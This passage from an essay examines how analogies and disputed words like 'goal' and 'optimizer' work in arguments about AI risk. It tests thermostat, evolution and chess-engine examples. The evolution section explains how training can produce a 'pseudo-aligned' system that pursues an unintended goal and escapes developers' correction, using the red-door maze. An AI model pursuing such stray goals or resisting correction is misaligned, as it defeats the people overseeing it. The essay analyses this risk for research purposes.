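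Byrnes made a similar complaint to the researcher David Manheim, who had argued that biotechnology risks are a poor analogy for AI risks because the differences are more compelling than the similarities. Byrnes thought this made no sense unless one knew what the analogy was for. For example, he and Manheim are extremely similar if the topic is how hearts work, but probably quite different if it is which films to watch.

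He then imagined how people might misuse the post. Somebody argues that developers should make superintelligent AI freely available because all technology is good and spreading knowledge is always good. A critic asks whether it would be good to publish a simple recipe for a new pandemic and advertise it in Times Square. If the first person replies that biotechnology is nothing like AI, they have missed the point, because the recipe is a counterexample to "always" even if the two have nothing in common.

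Manheim answered that he had meant the differences as a caution, and had said in the post that they aren't enough to rule out similar policies. He had heard people use the comparison badly and wanted them to be more careful. I don't think the two positions conflict much. A general warning may be good advice for an audience that keeps making the same mistake, but it doesn't refute any particular argument.

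*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives an example of an analogy with a clear purpose. It argues that governments should regulate AI because they regulate cigarettes, and AI may also do more harm than good. The relevant similarity is the possible harm, so the physical differences between cigarettes and AI don't matter. But if the argument were about how strict the rules should be, it would matter that researchers have measured the harm of smoking much more thoroughly than the harm of AI.

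Matthew Barnett made a broader case against analogies in 2024. He collected ten that people had used for AI risk, including alien species, nuclear weapons and the sorcerer's apprentice. He argued that such comparisons suggest that someone has a specific, credible model of how AI will behave, when often no one does. He also thinks people choose them selectively. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, animals that may be charming when small but could maul you as adults. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. He also asked why people who worry that AI might develop unintended goals compare it with human evolution instead of with how a person learns within a lifetime.

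Barnett accepts using analogies to explain an idea or to show that something is logically possible, but he objects to using them to show that it is likely. To judge how likely something is, he says, one should look for all the relevant examples, including those that evoke a different picture, and see how often it happens.

Several readers objected. One pointed out that nobody has a detailed theory of future AI. Barnett had described his own expectations as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, which the reader considered a roundabout form of reasoning by analogy. Another suggested presenting every analogy with a rival one and explaining where AI falls between them.

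Barnett's standard is a good one for estimating how often something happens, and the cases in the table clearly don't meet it. But we can also learn from an example by finding out why it turned out as it did, which is what Bartha's conditions require. A hand-raised chimpanzee can be dangerous because it inherits tendencies that its upbringing doesn't remove. A retriever is usually gentle because breeders selected for gentleness over many generations. We can't use either animal to estimate how likely an AI is to be dangerous, but each suggests something we could check about how developers train one.

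### Replacing the word

These ideas suggest a test for arguments that depend on a disputed word. Its main step is Yudkowsky's old advice to replace the symbol with the substance.

1. Write out the argument and find every place where the word occurs.
2. In each place, replace the word with the features that would make that sentence true.
3. Check whether the features are the same in every place. If they aren't, look for evidence that whatever has the first set also has the second.
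4. Ask why those features would lead to the property in the conclusion, and whether anything about the new case would prevent it.

The third step catches equivocation, including the kind Grace suspects in the word "goal-directed". The fourth catches the mistake in the swan example. An argument can pass the test and still have false premises. People can also disagree about which features make a sentence true, but the test at least focuses their disagreement on those features.

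### "A thermostat has goals, so goals are harmless"

Written out, the argument is:

1. A thermostat has a goal.
2. Thermostats are harmless.
3. So having a goal is harmless.

The word "goal" occurs in the first and third lines. The first line is true because a thermostat keeps bringing the room back to a set temperature. If we put that meaning into both lines, the argument becomes "A thermostat keeps bringing something back to a set value. Thermostats are harmless. So it is harmless for a system to keep bringing something back to a set value."

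The meaning no longer changes, but the argument is still bad. A thermostat is harmless mainly because it has one sensor and one switch, predicts nothing, and controls a heater of limited power, not because it has a goal. The same mechanism connected to the valves of a dam could flood a town while keeping some reading at its set value.

The argument is even worse if somebody applies its conclusion to an AI that plans. "Goal" in the third line then has to include predicting consequences and choosing among many actions, and the thermostat does neither. The argument works only if these extra features make no difference to safety, but they might give a system both a reason to interfere with people and a way to do it.

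One version of the argument, which we used earlier, still holds. A thermostat has a goal in the thin sense but doesn't resist being switched off, so having such a goal isn't *enough* to make a system resist. This is a counterexample, like the pandemic recipe, so it works however little a thermostat resembles an AI.

### "Evolution lost control of its product, so gradient descent will too"

The argument in full is:

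1. Evolution is an optimizer.
2. Evolution lost control of its product, human beings.
3. Gradient descent is an optimizer.
4. So gradient descent will lose control of its product.

We can test the argument by putting each definition in place of "optimizer". Under the search definition, the first line is false, because evolution doesn't represent an objective. Under the outcome definition, the first and third lines are true, because both processes produce improbable results, but this doesn't explain the second line. People who design bottle caps also produce improbable results, and the caps stay under control. The convergence definition doesn't explain the second line either. A heated room returns to its target temperature after a disturbance, but that is no reason to expect anything to escape control.

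"Lost control" also changes its meaning. For developers, losing control of an AI would mean that they could once correct it and no longer can. Evolution had no overseer who watched humans or tried to correct them. People simply began to act on old desires in ways that no longer had the effects that made those desires common. "Will" is also far too strong for a conclusion from one example.

To repair the argument, we should leave out the word and name the feature that does the work:

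1. Some processes keep whatever did well in past conditions, without specifying how it should work inside.
2. Two mechanisms can do equally well in those conditions and behave differently in new ones, and such a process has no way to prefer one of them on the basis of results.
3. Natural selection is such a process, and it produced a taste for sweet food that now leads many people to eat badly.
4. Gradient descent is also such a process.
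5. So gradient descent can produce a system that does well in training and pursues something else in new conditions.

This version works even if evolution had no objective. It also meets Bartha's first condition, because the second line explains why things go wrong. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system "pseudo-aligned", meaning that its objective agrees with the intended one on past training data but not reliably on future data.

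Their maze with red doors shows the mechanism exactly. Suppose that, before any results come in, a training method is three times as likely to produce a program that seeks doors as one that seeks red things. After each maze we can update these odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result for a door-seeker ÷ chance for a red-seeker)

While all the doors are red, a door-seeker and a red-seeker reach the door equally often, so the fraction is 1 and the odds are still 3 to 1 after a million mazes. In a maze with a blue door, a door-seeker always succeeds, but a red-seeker finds the door only one time in ten. If the program reaches the door in one such maze, the odds rise to 30 to 1.

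The calculation also shows which differences between evolution and AI training matter. Training may favour simple mechanisms, which changes the starting odds. Developers can also set up mazes with blue doors, whereas natural selection couldn't plan tests for future conditions. These differences affect how likely a stray goal is and whether anyone will notice it in time. The connection in the second line still holds, because developers have to think of blue doors before they can test for them. The repaired argument therefore supports the claim that training can produce a stray goal, but not that it will.

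Much the same is true of Quintin Pope's objection that selection shaped genes while training shapes the learned system itself. This difference could change the odds a lot. But training adjusts a network's parameters according to results on the training data, so even very direct adjustments can't distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same results on that data.

### "This model runs no search, so it is no optimizer and is safe"

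This argument has two conclusions, and the chess engine is the good example behind both:

1. A chess engine is an optimizer because it searches.
2. This model runs no search as a chess engine does.
3. So this model isn't an optimizer.
4. So this model is safe.

The second line is true, probably because no separate program lists the model's options and scores them. Reaching the third line by the search definition requires the stronger claim that nothing inside the network compares options either. The same gap appeared with Leela's network, which may or may not compare the future moves it represents.

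We also have to say what "this model" includes. Suppose a company runs a network ten times on each request, scores the ten answers with a second network, and acts on the best one. Neither network has to search, but the whole system lists its options and picks the one with the highest score. Inspecting only the first network would therefore give the wrong answer about the whole system.

If someone has checked all this and found no search anywhere, the third line is true under the search definition. Concluding that the system is "safe" takes a further premise, that only systems that compare options are dangerous. This premise looks doubtful when it is stated without the word "optimizer". A table of perfect chess moves compares nothing and would still beat everyone, and a virus can be dangerous without having plans. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary for the danger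 they describe. A large collection of habits could be enough, if training had fitted them together well.

A system can also search without being dangerous, as Stockfish does: it searches very hard and is harmless. What a model can do and predict may matter more for judging its safety than whether it searches.

A narrower version of the argument is better. Some harms require a system to find a plan unlike anything in its training. Comparing options helps with this, as it helps Stockfish in unfamiliar chess positions. So good evidence that a model doesn't compare options is some reason to expect it to be less capable in very unfamiliar situations, including less capable of causing harm. That evidence shouldn't reassure us about harms that resemble what the model learned in training, because habits work well there.
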